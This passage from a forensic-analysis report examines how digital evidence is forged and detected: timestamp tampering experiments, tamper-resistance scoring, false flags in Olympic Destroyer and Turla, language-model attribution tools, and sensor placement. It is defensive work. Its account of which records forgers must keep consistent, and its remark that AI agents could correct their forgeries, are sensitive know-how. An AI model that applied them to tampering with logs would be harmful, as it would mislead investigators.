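| Add a connection to memory | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Add a connection to memory | Conference teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Remove a website visit | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Remove a website visit, with clearer instructions | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
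| Remove a website visit | Conference teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Examiners missed more forgeries in two of the removal experiments, but this doesn't show that erasing evidence is easier than inventing it. In the first, students disagreed about what counted as success. Deleting the whole browsing history removes the record of the visit, but an empty history is suspicious on a browser that people clearly used. The researchers had to change the background story partway through. In the conference contest, teams earned more points for confident answers, so most claimed high confidence regardless of how sure they were, and some guessed. Schneider and colleagues considered the data from all three experiments too noisy to support conclusions.

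They drew three lessons for later experiments. Few people have the necessary skills, so the experiments should be designed to work with few participants. Researchers should pilot the wording of the task, since whether a forgery succeeds depends partly on what an examiner regards as suspicious. They should also select convincing forgeries, give each to at least two examiners and preferably interview the examiners, because they cannot tell from a single verdict whether a forgery escaped notice because it was good or because the examiner was tired.

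### What a clean examination is worth

These error rates let us drop the assumption that forging always succeeds. For the timestamps in the company's case, a forging probability of 0.3 reduced the likelihood ratio from 30 to about 1.9. Suppose an examiner now searches for tampering, finds none, and is as accurate as the five conference teams of 2019. She would clear 91.3 percent of genuine records and 17.6 percent of forged ones, so:

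P(e and cleared | O) = 0.3 × 0.176 + 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.913 ≈ 0.066

P(e and cleared | I) = 0.6 × 0.913 ≈ 0.548

LR ≈ 8

The clean examination raises the ratio from about 2 to about 8, but not back to 30. With the error rates from the later contest on removed website visits, it would rise only to about 3. Neither contest tested forged timestamps on a company server, so these figures only illustrate how much the value of finding nothing depends on the examiner and the quality of the search. An investigator should therefore record how thorough the search was.

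A finding of forgery needs similar care. About half the images in the contests were forgeries, but forgery is presumably much rarer among the records in a typical investigation. If one record in 100 were forged, an examiner with the 2019 teams' error rates would flag about 9.4 of every 100 records as forged, and fewer than one of those would be a forgery. A suspicious detail, such as a clock that stopped synchronising, is therefore a reason to investigate further before calling the record a fake.

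### Why one change leads to another

Forging digital evidence without being noticed is hard because computers record most actions in several places. When someone downloads a picture, the browser updates its history and cache, and the file system records when the new file appeared. A forger who fakes the download or changes when it happened has to make all these records agree. Schneider and colleagues concluded in 2022 that changing only content is much safer for a forger than changing metadata, the information a system keeps about its data, such as times and references between records. Each timestamp or reference the forger corrects can contradict another one.

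Command histories are among the easiest records to edit. In the memory experiment, many forgers altered the copy held in memory. Examiners noticed duplicate commands, incomplete entries and sequences that made no sense. One forger changed the times in the history but not the recorded start time of the program that had supposedly run the commands. An examiner who had seen only the history might have believed it.

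Some of these copies are harder to forge than others, as file timestamps show. Suppose the company's server uses NTFS, the standard Windows file system. NTFS keeps two sets of times for each file in an index called the master file table. Windows displays the main set in the file's properties. The other set is stored with the file's name, and normally only the Windows kernel changes it.

| Where a time is recorded | Who could normally change it |
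|---|---|
| In the file's own text, such as a dated comment | Anyone who can edit the file |
| In a program's records, such as browser history | Anyone holding the account that runs the program |
| In the file's main timestamps | Anyone allowed to modify the file, with suitable software |
| In the timestamps stored with the file's name | The kernel, or someone with low-level access to the disk |
| In the file system's change journal and the Windows event logs | An administrator, usually with added software |

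An intruder with only the employee's account could therefore change the copying script's main timestamps to the afternoon, but would have trouble making the lower rows match. This distinction is much weaker on a home computer, where the owner is usually also the administrator and only has to click "Allow".

Even without a second copy of the time, the order of records can reveal a change. Text logs usually run from oldest to newest, and databases number their entries as they add them, so an altered time may not fit its position. Some of these contradictions have innocent causes. Many systems count time from 1 January 1970, so a file with that date may have been altered by a forger or created by a program that never set the date.

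### Forging on a running machine

The disk and memory forgers worked on copies that were not running, so the system did not record their changes. An intruder logged in to a company server lacks this advantage. *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering* (Vanini, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) calls the two situations dead and live tampering, and reports a study of the live kind.

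Ten master's students received a Windows 10 computer on which a fictional suspect had read an email explaining that certain pictures were illegal, and had then downloaded some. They had two weeks to make it look as if the suspect had downloaded the pictures before reading the email, and so had not known they were illegal. They had administrator rights but had to make every change on the running system. The researchers studied logbooks and questionnaires from all ten students and interviewed three. They wanted to know why forging is hard, so they did not measure how many forgeries an examiner would catch.

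They distinguish between first-order traces, which are contradictions in the altered data, and second-order traces, which come from the act of tampering, such as a record that someone ran an editing tool. According to the extended version of the study, *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025), the students dealt with second-order traces in three ways:

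- Three students chose tools that they expected to leave few or innocent-looking traces, and did little about the traces that remained.
- Two concentrated on the email or the download and largely ignored the traces of their own work. One of them thought that trying to remove these "would continue indefinitely".
- Five tried both to limit the new traces and to remove them, and then had to deal with the traces of the removal. The student who went furthest said that the work got harder with every round and called it a "chain of issues".

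All ten students began with the records of the email program or the browser, and only a few went on to those of the file system. The researchers believe that forgers have limited time and knowledge, and use them on whatever is easiest to change. Two students considered deleting the Windows event logs but decided that an empty log would look too suspicious. Three decided against altering the email because the mail server might still hold the true time. One accidentally gave every timestamp the same value. Nine checked their work, but any check made on the machine itself also left traces.

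Making a single false edit can be much easier than making it consistent with the other records. An intruder can type a false line into the command history in seconds, but making it agree with the file timestamps, process records and event logs may take days, and on a company server, changing some of those records requires access that the intruder lacks. An artifact that anyone could forge therefore deserves more weight when it agrees with records that would have been hard to change along with it.

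### Scoring how well a source resists tampering

Casey's scale asks investigators to separate sources that are hard to tamper with from those that are not, but it leaves them to decide which is which. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024), in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, offer a way to do this. They score a source on seven factors:

1. whether the user can see it
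2. whether the user has permission to change it
3. whether the machine has software that can edit it
4. whether anything suggests that someone used such software, especially on this source
5. whether it is encrypted, and who could get the key
6. whether its format is plain text or something harder to edit by hand
7. whether its structure makes changes easy to automate

Each factor gets a score from 1 to 3, where 3 means the greatest concern about tampering. The scores depend on the machine and the user as well as the type of record. One example covers the two sets of NTFS timestamps on a machine where someone has added a tool for altering the main set. Another compares the records Windows makes when someone connects a USB device, including a plain-text device log and the event logs.

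| Factor | Main timestamps | Timestamps stored with the name | Device log, home PC | Event logs, home PC | Device log, company PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Permissions | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Editing software | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Signs of editing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Encryption | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Format | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Structure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

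If the two sets of timestamps disagree, the set stored with the file's name is stronger evidence by this comparison, because the added tool cannot change it. On the home PC, the event logs are stronger evidence than the device log, because Windows includes a program for reading and clearing event logs but none for editing single entries. The device log is much less of a concern on a company PC whose user is not an administrator.

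Vanini and colleagues warn against adding up the scores, because a 3 for visibility is not equivalent to a 3 for permissions. They had no data on how much each factor matters, and they based the scores on argument and worked examples rather than measurements of forging effort. The journal version (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2025) describes the framework as a way to assess *relative* tamper resistance. That description fits the framework's use, which is to help an investigator choose between conflicting records.

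The framework does not score command histories, but the home PC's device log is a close match. Anyone holding the employee's account can see the history, has permission to change it and can edit it with an ordinary text editor. It is also unencrypted and stored as plain text. The history would get a 3 on those five factors and probably a 2 for structure. The score for signs of editing depends on what other records show. Working it out is worth the investigator's time because it concerns what happened on this server.

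The script's main timestamps are easier to forge than their scores in the table suggest. They score 1 for visibility and permissions because ordinary users cannot open the master file table. But users can see the timestamps in a file's properties, and software can change them through Windows without opening the master file table. Both factors should get a 3 if we score what the account holder can do to the timestamps. The investigator should also compare them with the times stored with the file's name. A mismatch would be a reason to look closer, though unpacking an archive can also cause one.

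These scores don't give a value for *f*, but they suggest it could be high for both artifacts if the intruder had a motive. The framework also scores each source on one device separately, so it doesn't reflect how hard it is to keep several sources consistent, which the student forgers struggled to do.

### How far the student experiments carry over

The samples are very small. Across both rounds of the website experiment, examiners caught all eight forgeries. If three forgeries in ten normally escaped notice, examiners would still catch eight out of eight about 6 percent of the time. The conference contests produced many more verdicts, but these were made under time pressure and some were guesses.

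The forgers were students doing coursework. Professional intruders may know the system better and may have practised on copies of it, while many ordinary offenders know less than these students and have less time. Vanini and colleagues intend their framework for ordinary cases and say that cases involving highly skilled attackers would need finer scoring.

The examiners also knew that forgeries were likely, so they probably searched harder than an investigator with no reason to doubt a log would. An ordinary investigation may miss a forgery that a determined search would expose. The likelihood ratio of 8 calculated earlier therefore applies only if the investigator deliberately looked for tampering.

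Real cases cannot easily fill these gaps. In a talk on the 2022 paper, Forensic Focus' *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments*, the speaker explains that researchers cannot study good forgeries in the real world because they would not notice them. In a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, examiners found altered and deleted records by comparing recovered old copies of laboratory databases with the later version. This shows that even a well-resourced forger can leave traces, but not how often such forgers succeed. The two best teams in the 2021 contest disagreed about whether a perfect forgery is possible.

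The disk and memory studies also predate capable AI assistants. In the live study, in late 2023, some of the less experienced students asked AI tools for information while they prepared. More capable systems could make forging easier still, because much of the work is finding where a system records an event and checking that the records agree. In the website experiment, forgeries made by programs were easier to detect, but the people who wrote the programs did not see the results. That finding may not apply to an AI agent, which could inspect and correct its changes. The agent would still leave traces of its own activity and need access to every record it changed.

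*Reasoning about artefact tampering* (Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh, 2026) cites an earlier review by Neale that found 27 published techniques for recognising tampering, none with a public implementation that investigators could use. The paper also discusses a machine-learning system from 2019 that classified NTFS timestamps as genuine or manipulated with 95 percent accuracy in tests on simulated data. The system could not show which features led to a classification, which would be a serious weakness in court.

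Neale and colleagues propose a formal description of tampering. When records are destroyed, they ask whether any record of the original event survives and whether the destruction leaves its own trace. If neither happens, an examiner may have nothing to find, but simple design choices can make this kind of destruction difficult. In their example, a payments database numbers its transactions in order, so deleting one leaves a gap. An expert first describes what normal records and known attacks look like, and their method then reports tampering when too many of a file's features look wrong. This would let less experienced investigators use the expert's knowledge. So far they have illustrated the method only with brief examples and have not measured how often it misses a forgery or flags a genuine file.

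## What do false flags show about code strings and other signs of authorship?

The student forgers altered records of what happened on a computer. An attacker can also plant evidence about who was responsible, such as the initials in the company's copying script. Analysts call this a false flag when it is meant to make an attack look like someone else's work. A well-known example is Olympic Destroyer, malware that hit computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea.

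### The clues in Olympic Destroyer

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, wrote that the attack had reportedly taken the Olympic website offline, so people could not print their tickets, and had cut reporters' wireless access. Researchers found that the malware resembled older programs linked to three hacking groups, the North Korean group Lazarus and the Chinese groups APT3 and APT10. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label for skilled groups that often work for states. Researchers also found resemblances to NotPetya, a destructive program that struck Ukraine and then spread worldwide in June 2017.

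| Clue | Points to | Who else could have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| A check for a file named much like those in a bank-theft tool | Lazarus | Anyone who had read the published analysis of that tool |
| A routine that wipes only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | Anyone who had read the same analysis |
| 18.5 percent of code shared with a password-stealing tool | APT3 | Anyone who had downloaded Mimikatz, the open-source program behind both |
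| A function for generating encryption keys | APT10 | Anyone able to copy it from APT10's malware |
| Similar ways of stealing passwords and spreading | NotPetya | Anyone using the same public tools |

The wiping routine was the stronger of the two clues to Lazarus, because Talos knew of it only in these two programs. But the defence company BAE Systems had already publicly described both the routine and the file names. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, notes that BAE's researchers had used a shared wiping function to connect the malware from a bank theft in Bangladesh to North Korea. Publishing such findings helps other analysts recognise the group, but it also shows imitators what to copy. A clue can therefore become easier to forge once analysts explain why they rely on it.

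The resemblance to APT3 was weak evidence for a different reason. Two groups that both took code from Mimikatz could share 18.5 percent of their code without either having copied the other. Recorded Future points out that analysts can measure shared code down to a percentage of bytes, but that interpreting the result takes an expert.

The NotPetya clues were just as easy to produce. Olympic Destroyer contained but never used four data structures from a public demonstration of EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that NotPetya also used. Talos thought they were probably a trap for analysts, though they might have been left over from an abandoned feature. The US later accused two men of working on both programs. If the accusation is right, the resemblance pointed to the real culprits, and anyone who dismissed it because it looked planted was mistaken.

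### A header that did not fit its program

The security company Kaspersky found a more striking link to Lazarus and described it on its research blog, Securelist. Microsoft's build tools add an undocumented block of data, the Rich header, near the start of most Windows programs. It lists the tools used to build the program and how many items each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the component that destroyed files, was identical to one in a program by BlueNoroff, a branch of Lazarus. If both headers were genuine, the two programs came from the same build environment.

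Suppose, using invented figures, that such a match appears in 10 of every 100 attacks by Lazarus and, by accident, in one of every million attacks by anyone else. The likelihood ratio in favour of Lazarus would be 100,000. If other groups also deliberately copied a Lazarus header in 2 of every 100 attacks, the ratio would fall to about 5.

Kaspersky's analysts then compared the header with the rest of the wiper. The header described a program built from three C++ source files with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's development software. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its startup code matched only Visual Studio 2010. Nearly identical code built with the 2010 version has a completely different header, which lists 14 C++ items instead of three. The analysts concluded that someone had copied the header from BlueNoroff's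 program.

Copying the header was easy because the wiper would run the same way whatever the header contained. Making the header match the wiper would have taken more work, since the attackers would have had to build the wiper with the older tools and from the same number of parts. The students who forged timestamps had a similar problem in making one false record agree with many others.

A second copy of the wiper, uploaded from France to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, supported Kaspersky's conclusion. Its header appeared genuine, and it lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutdown. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers built this copy in a hurry and forgot to fake the header. The copy's compile time, shortly after the attack, fits that account, although the attackers could have altered it. The upload time was harder to forge because the scanning service recorded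 it.

The mismatch meant the header was no longer evidence for Lazarus, but it barely helped identify the real attackers, because anyone with a copy of the BlueNoroff program could have taken the header. It also didn't completely clear Lazarus. If Lazarus would plant its own old header as a double bluff in 1 of every 1,000 attacks, the mismatched header favours another group by 20 to 1. If Lazarus would do so in 20 of every 1,000, the header favours neither.

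### What carried the attribution

Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, from March 2018, left open who was responsible for the attack. Kaspersky found that the attackers used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had also used, but anyone can rent from such companies. The UK later blamed a Russian unit and listed nine names researchers use for it, but Sofacy is not among them. The overlap with Sofacy therefore seems to have pointed to the right country but the wrong group.

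The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) attributed the attacks to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with a probability of 95 percent or more. It also said the unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The US announced charges against six of the unit's officers the same day. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that the officers and their colleagues imitated Lazarus malware as a false flag.

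Neither document gives all the evidence behind it, but the indictment includes many details that nobody could have learned from the malware. It names the officers who allegedly developed parts of Olympic Destroyer and describes what individuals did on particular days. For example, it alleges that on 28 November 2017 one officer wrote a deceptive email in the name of an Olympic official, and that the group sent a version to 29 addresses at the Games' domain later that day. It also describes lookalike web addresses, accounts with a bulk-email service, and servers and accounts that the group used against several victims. Actions like these leave records with email providers, domain registrars and hosting companies, and an attacker can't easily change those records.

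The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) thanks Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and the UK's intelligence services, among others, for their help. The attribution therefore probably relied more on records held by outside companies and intelligence services than on the code. Code still played some part, since the UK also cited the unit's known capabilities in the wider campaign against the Games. The US charges are accusations, and the law presumes the defendants innocent unless proven guilty.

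### Turla and the real Iranian traces

A careful analyst could show that the header in Olympic Destroyer was fake, but in a case the UK and US disclosed in October 2019, the misleading traces were real. Turla, a hacking group that many researchers consider Russian, had broken into an Iranian hacking group's systems and was using its infrastructure and tools. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) summarises the UK and US findings. The security company Symantec identified the Iranian group as APT34.

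Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) reports that Turla could use APT34's control servers to deploy its own malicious code and could access the code it needed to build its own "Iranian" tools. SC Media reported that the campaign lasted 18 months and reached systems in more than 35 countries. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as judging that the tools' makers almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

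An investigator who found one of these tools on a victim's computer, with a connection from an Iranian group's server, would have had two genuine pieces of evidence for an Iranian attack. The investigator would have found no sign of forgery in either. Turla's use of the tools and server resembles a staged action, though its purpose may not have been to mislead investigators. The British centre said Turla used the tools and access to meet its own intelligence needs.

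The forging cost *f* should therefore include only what the attacker spends to leave false evidence beyond what they would have spent for other reasons. In the earlier example, an intruder would not spend 50 units on a second break-in to gain 20 units from misleading the investigator. But if the break-in also brings stolen documents worth 200 units, the intruder will do it anyway, and the misdirection adds no cost.

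The order of events distinguished the two groups. NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019) says that in some cases the implant, a hidden program for controlling a computer, was first installed from an address associated with Iranian groups and later accessed from Turla's infrastructure. Some victims also had Snake, one of Turla's own tools. An investigator with records from only the first day could have correctly identified an Iranian intrusion and missed the Russian one. Iranian and Russian involvement were not mutually exclusive, so a method that forced a choice between them would have given a wrong answer even with perfect evidence.

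### Ranking the evidence by forging cost

The two cases suggest the following order, from the cheapest evidence to forge to the most expensive:

| Evidence of authorship | A cheap way to produce it | What would cost much more |
|---|---|---|
| Language strings and comments | Typing or pasting text | Writing naturally through weeks of negotiation with a victim |
| Compile times | Changing one value | Making the time agree with outside records |
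| Build paths (names of the developer's folders that remain in a program) | Changing a line of text | Making the path agree with the rest of the build data |
| Reused code | Copying public code or a published description | Obtaining code that has never left the other group |
| Infrastructure | Renting from the same company | Taking over the other group's servers |
| Working habits | Following techniques from public reports | Keeping them up through a long intrusion |
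| Long-run targeting | Attacking one victim the other group might choose | Attacking the other group's usual targets for years |

Text comes first in the table because attackers choose it freely, often for reasons unrelated to where they come from. The US indictment accuses the Russian officers of sending about 78 deceptive emails in Korean to Korean recipients, and of using destructive malware that filled victims' files with a phrase from the television series *Mr. Robot*. A Korean comment in a program's code may look like a sign of the attackers' nationality, even though nobody would read the emails or the phrase that way.

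Compile times and build paths are slightly more useful than code strings because analysts can check them against other data. Reused code varies more in its value as evidence of authorship. Public code is nearly worthless, whereas a private function is good evidence until another group obtains a sample and copies it. The value of infrastructure varies as much, from a rented server at the low end to one that an attacker had to steal from a rival at the high end.

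A group's choice of targets over several years is the hardest sign of authorship to forge. According to the indictment, the Russian unit's targets over four years included Ukraine's electricity companies, a French presidential campaign, and organisations investigating the poisoning of a former Russian officer in Britain. To imitate that pattern, another state would have to spend years attacking targets it might not care about. A single victim is much weaker evidence, because a state that wants to frame a rival can choose a victim the rival dislikes.

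The ranges overlap, so an investigator should judge the particular artifact rather than its category. For example, the table lists working habits as harder to forge than infrastructure, but copying a single technique is easier than gaining control of APT34's servers. Records that link several attacks can also help before anyone knows who was behind them. If one server appears in three attacks, evidence from all three can be used to assess the same suspect, provided nobody else took over the server in between.

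### Is behaviour hard to fake?

Rani, Saha and Shukla (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution*, rate 13 kinds of evidence on how well they resist manipulation, which they call integrity. They rate attackers' techniques, choice of victims and malware code high, because attackers can hardly fake or change these "without compromising their operational capabilities". They rate language and writing style medium, and control servers low.

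The reason they give applies mainly to attackers who want to hide their own habits. A group that abandons its usual methods may well work less effectively, but a false flag only requires adding another group's traces. The makers of Olympic Destroyer put a BlueNoroff header on a working wiper, and it still destroyed files. That case is hard to reconcile with the high rating for malware code. The low rating for control servers also fits poorly with the case of Turla, which had to break into another group's systems to use its servers.

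*Chasing the Shadows* (Rani, Saha and colleagues, 2024) calls techniques the hardest thing for attackers to fabricate, and cites the Pyramid of Pain. But Bianco's pyramid ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to give up, not by how hard they are to forge. Giving up phishing emails might ruin a group's operations, but imitating another group's phishing emails is fairly easy. MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists the techniques each known group has used, so an imitator can read the same descriptions as the analysts.

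Many techniques are also too common to identify anyone, even when nobody is faking. CAPTAIN, the attribution method in *Chasing the Shadows*, compares sequences of techniques with 580 sequences from past campaigns by 11 groups. Its precision was 61 percent for its first choice and 70 percent for its first two. CAPTAIN takes an unordered set of techniques and arranges them by the usual stages of an attack. An imitator who copied the right set would therefore probably reproduce much of the sequence, even though a whole sequence should be harder to fake than a few techniques.

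Public tools make groups look alike even faster. The Russian officers allegedly used a program for hiding data in images eight days after its release.

NotPetya shows how easily an attacker can imitate some of an extortionist's behaviour, and which part is harder to imitate. According to the indictment, its makers designed it to look like Petya, an existing program that locked victims' files and demanded money. NotPetya also encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but its makers could not have restored the files even if a victim paid. A criminal business needs to return files at least some of the time, whereas the indictment describes NotPetya's purpose as destructive. Behaviour is therefore better evidence when imitating it convincingly would defeat the attacker's own purpose. This is close to Jervis's idea that some signs are too integral to an actor to fake.

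A false flag is also harder to maintain the longer an operation lasts. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malware in updates to widely used network software, avoided drawing attention for months and used legitimate passwords to reach US government agencies and companies. According to Rani and colleagues' survey, analysts attributed the attack to the Russian group APT29 from a combination of the code, servers, working methods and choice of victims. An imitator would have had to keep all of these consistent for the whole operation. Targeting alone could not have identified APT29, because many states would have wanted access to those victims.

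Language models make some of these signs easier to forge. Someone who knows no Korean can use one to write fluent Korean comments, or to write new code in the style of published samples. As models get better at long tasks, they may also make it easier to copy another group's methods throughout an intrusion. They do not by themselves give an attacker control of a rival's servers or a record of attacks going back years. Evidence near the top of the table, which was already easy to forge, should therefore lose more weight than evidence near the bottom.

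### What language-model systems do with these clues

Some researchers now use language models to name the group behind an attack. One such system, AURA (Rani and Shukla, 2025), takes as input an attack's techniques, internet addresses, file hashes, malware names, tools and dates. It searches 2,199 threat reports for passages with similar meaning, and another model checks whether those passages are relevant. A final model then names the most likely group and writes a justification.

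Rani and Shukla tested AURA on 30 reports published after the models' training data ended, with web search turned off. They counted AURA as correct on a report if any of three attempts gave the right answer.

| Model | Group, first choice | Group, first two | Country, first choice | Country, first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

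GPT-4o's first choice was correct for 19 of the 30 reports, which is far better than guessing among more than 150 known groups. But with so few reports, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 45 to 78 percent. The models are several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

AURA's inputs span the whole forging-cost table, but nothing in its design gives less weight to those that are easier to forge. The intermediate model checks whether a passage is relevant, not whether an attacker could have planted the clue that retrieved it. Rani and Shukla acknowledge that the justifications do not weigh the evidence, and suggest adding confidence scores or explicit chains of reasoning. A planted clue could even have an advantage in the search step, because a trace copied from Lazarus will tend to match old reports about Lazarus.

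None of the tests used planted clues. The test data also came from finished threat reports, whose writers had already investigated the attacks and decided which traces to include. An investigator in the middle of a case has to work with unfiltered traces. AURA also could not have found the false header in Olympic Destroyer by itself from this kind of input, because it receives a list of extracted details, and Kaspersky's analysts found the contradiction by examining the program.

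A clue that is easy to forge can affect attribution even when nobody planted it to mislead investigators. In a report on a Lazarus campaign, the attackers had used email domains similar to those of Naver, a popular South Korean service. AURA wrongly ranked Kimsuky, another North Korean group, first and Lazarus second, partly because the domains fitted Kimsuky's habits. The attackers presumably chose the names to deceive their victims, but anyone who wanted to frame Kimsuky could have registered similar ones.

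Rani and Shukla measured how readable, varied and coherent the written justifications were, and asked GPT-4o to score them. The average scores were 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for informativeness. None of these measures tests whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A fluent justification based on a copied header could score just as well as a sound one.

A model that reads the malware's code directly could check for contradictions, but its input would also include more text that the attacker chose. An attacker can change the comments and variable names in a script without affecting what it does. Compiling a program normally removes the comments but leaves many text strings. An investigator can test how much a model relies on names and comments by replacing them with neutral ones and asking the same question again. If the model no longer names the same group, its first answer depended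 on evidence that took the attacker almost no effort to write.

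## What do kernel-level sensors and out-of-band telemetry add?

A sensor's record is usually harder to falsify than a comment or a variable name because the attacker doesn't write it. How much harder depends on where the sensor's software runs. In the company's case, a kernel event showed that an unfamiliar remote-access program had started the copying script. Starting a program can leave traces in at least six places, and an intruder would need different access to falsify each one.

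### One program start in six places

Suppose the company's server is a Windows virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others) rented from a cloud provider.

| Place | What it can record | What someone must control to write a false record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | The remote-access program's own account of a session | The program, or often just the account that runs it | Anything done through another program |
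| User-mode library | A program's request to start another one | The program making the request | Programs that bypass the library |
| Kernel | The new process, its parent and its account | The kernel, or the software that passes its records on | Code loaded into a process that is already running |
| Hypervisor | Changes in the virtual machine's memory and processor | The hypervisor or its management account | What those changes mean, which other software has to work out |
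| Network tap | Traffic the new program sends later | The tap or its storage | Programs that send nothing, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Cloud control log | A request to run a command through the provider's management service | The provider's logging system | Programs started in any other way |

The first two places offer little protection. An application log is often as easy to edit as the command history. A user-mode library is shared code that a program loads into its own memory and calls when it needs the operating system, so a sensor there runs inside the program it monitors. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also notes that attackers can avoid some records by using lower-level functions or calling the kernel directly.

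The kernel is better protected because ordinary application code cannot access any part of its memory, as James Madison University's *Kernel Basics* explains. Every new process needs the kernel, so a sensor there also records programs that bypass the libraries. But it would record fairly little about the copying script. Windows runs a script by starting an interpreter, a program that reads the script and carries it out. The kernel event records that the interpreter started and the command line that named the script, but not the script's text.

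A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, sits beneath their operating systems, so a sensor there can keep working after an intruder takes over a virtual machine's kernel. However, the sensor observes memory and processor activity, and other software has to deduce from these which program started. That software often relies on the kernel's list of processes, which the intruder can alter.

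The network tap captures the connection that the script made after the program start, but it doesn't record the start itself or which program on the server made the connection. Encryption usually hides the contents, but not the addresses, times and amounts of data. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) rates data that a sensor reads from a protocol's header above data from the payload (the content being carried), because attackers can obscure payloads.

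The cloud control log lists requests to the provider, such as creating a machine or changing a permission. Customers usually cannot write entries in it, although a customer's cloud administrator may be able to switch off part of the logging or delete stored copies. The log shows which credentials were used, not who used them, so if an intruder uses an administrator's stolen password, the entry will correctly name the administrator's account.

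If an intruder controls only the server, the last three places in the table are out-of-band. The compromised machine produces the kernel event itself, so that event is not out-of-band. The intruder can't tamper with the copy that reached another server within seconds, provided the second server stores its logs safely.

Investigators who compare records from different machines must also allow for clock errors. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) state in *SoK*, a survey of intrusion detection from computers' own records, that two timestamps prove which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' maximum errors. Suppose the server's clock is accurate to within two seconds and the tap's to within one. If the tap shows the connection starting two seconds before the script did, the records don't contradict each other. Larger errors are common. In a 2007 study of about 8,000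 web servers, cited by Heinzl and Nissl, only about 74 percent were within ten seconds of a reference clock.

### How Summiting the Pyramid scores a detection

Summiting the Pyramid is the Center's extension of the Pyramid of Pain, and defenders use it to score detection rules. A detection rule is a set of conditions that raises an alert when a record meets them. The current scheme, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* sets out, has five levels:

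| Level | What the rule relies on | Example | What an attacker must do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Something every version of a technique involves | The registry entry for a scheduled task | Give up the technique |
| 4 | Something some versions of it involve | A change to a particular field in the company's user directory | Use a substantially different version |
| 3 | Tools already on the system, or activity inside the network boundary | The command line of a built-in Windows tool | Avoid or alter a tool the organisation manages |
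| 2 | Tools the attacker brings, or activity outside the boundary | Command-line options specific to such a tool | Modify the tool |
| 1 | Values that are easy to change | A file name, hash or internet address | Change the value |

A second dimension describes the sensor. Records from a computer are sorted into application (A), user-mode (U) and kernel-mode (K) columns, and network records into payload (P) and header (H) columns. A rule's score combines both dimensions, so 2U means a level 2 rule that uses a user-mode sensor. Version 3.0 also added guidance on judging whether ambiguous activity is malicious and on linking techniques that tend to occur together.

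One of the Center's worked examples is a rule for detecting ADFind, a tool that searches a Windows network's directory of users and computers. The rule raises an alert when a program's file name ends in "adfind.exe" and its command line contains certain options that ADFind uses. The records come from Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, and the Center places its process-start event in the user-mode column. An attacker can rename the file, so the name is at level 1. Avoiding the options would require changing the tool's source code, so they are at level 2.

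The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* explains how to merge such scores. A rule that joins two conditions with AND gets the lower of their scores, because an attacker who avoids either condition avoids the alert. A rule that joins them with OR gets the higher score, because the attacker has to avoid both. The ADFind rule uses AND, so it scores 1U. The Center then replaces the file name with the original name stored inside the program. An attacker has to recompile or edit the program to change that name, so both conditions are now at level 2 and the rule scores 2U.

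*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), the newest work on the scheme, adds a measure of breadth called coverage, which is the share of the known ways of carrying out a technique that a team's rules can detect. A team that detects two out of eight has a coverage of 2/8. A calculator then combines coverage with scores for robustness (how hard a signal is to evade or manipulate) and precision (how well it separates malicious from normal activity).

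### Hard to avoid, easy to produce

Like Bianco's original pyramid, the scheme measures how hard it is to evade detection, not how hard it is to forge a record. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense excluded tampering from the first version and assumed that defenders could trust their data sources. Feffer's definition of robustness includes manipulation, but in her examples attackers change something to avoid an alert.

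Event 4688, the Windows record of a process starting, illustrates the difference. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Observables Quick Search* puts this event in the kernel column and the program name it records at level 1, so a rule that relies on the name alone scores 1K. The level is low because anyone can rename a program, which makes the name weak evidence of which program ran. The event is still strong evidence that some program ran, because creating one for a program that never ran would require control of the kernel or of the software that writes its records.

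By contrast, the registry entry for a scheduled task is at level 5 because Windows creates it whichever method someone uses to schedule the task. Yet anyone allowed to schedule tasks can produce one by scheduling something harmless. If the company's employee wanted to suggest that an intruder had set up a way back into the server, creating this record would take almost no effort. An investigator who treated the levels as degrees of trust would give it the most weight.

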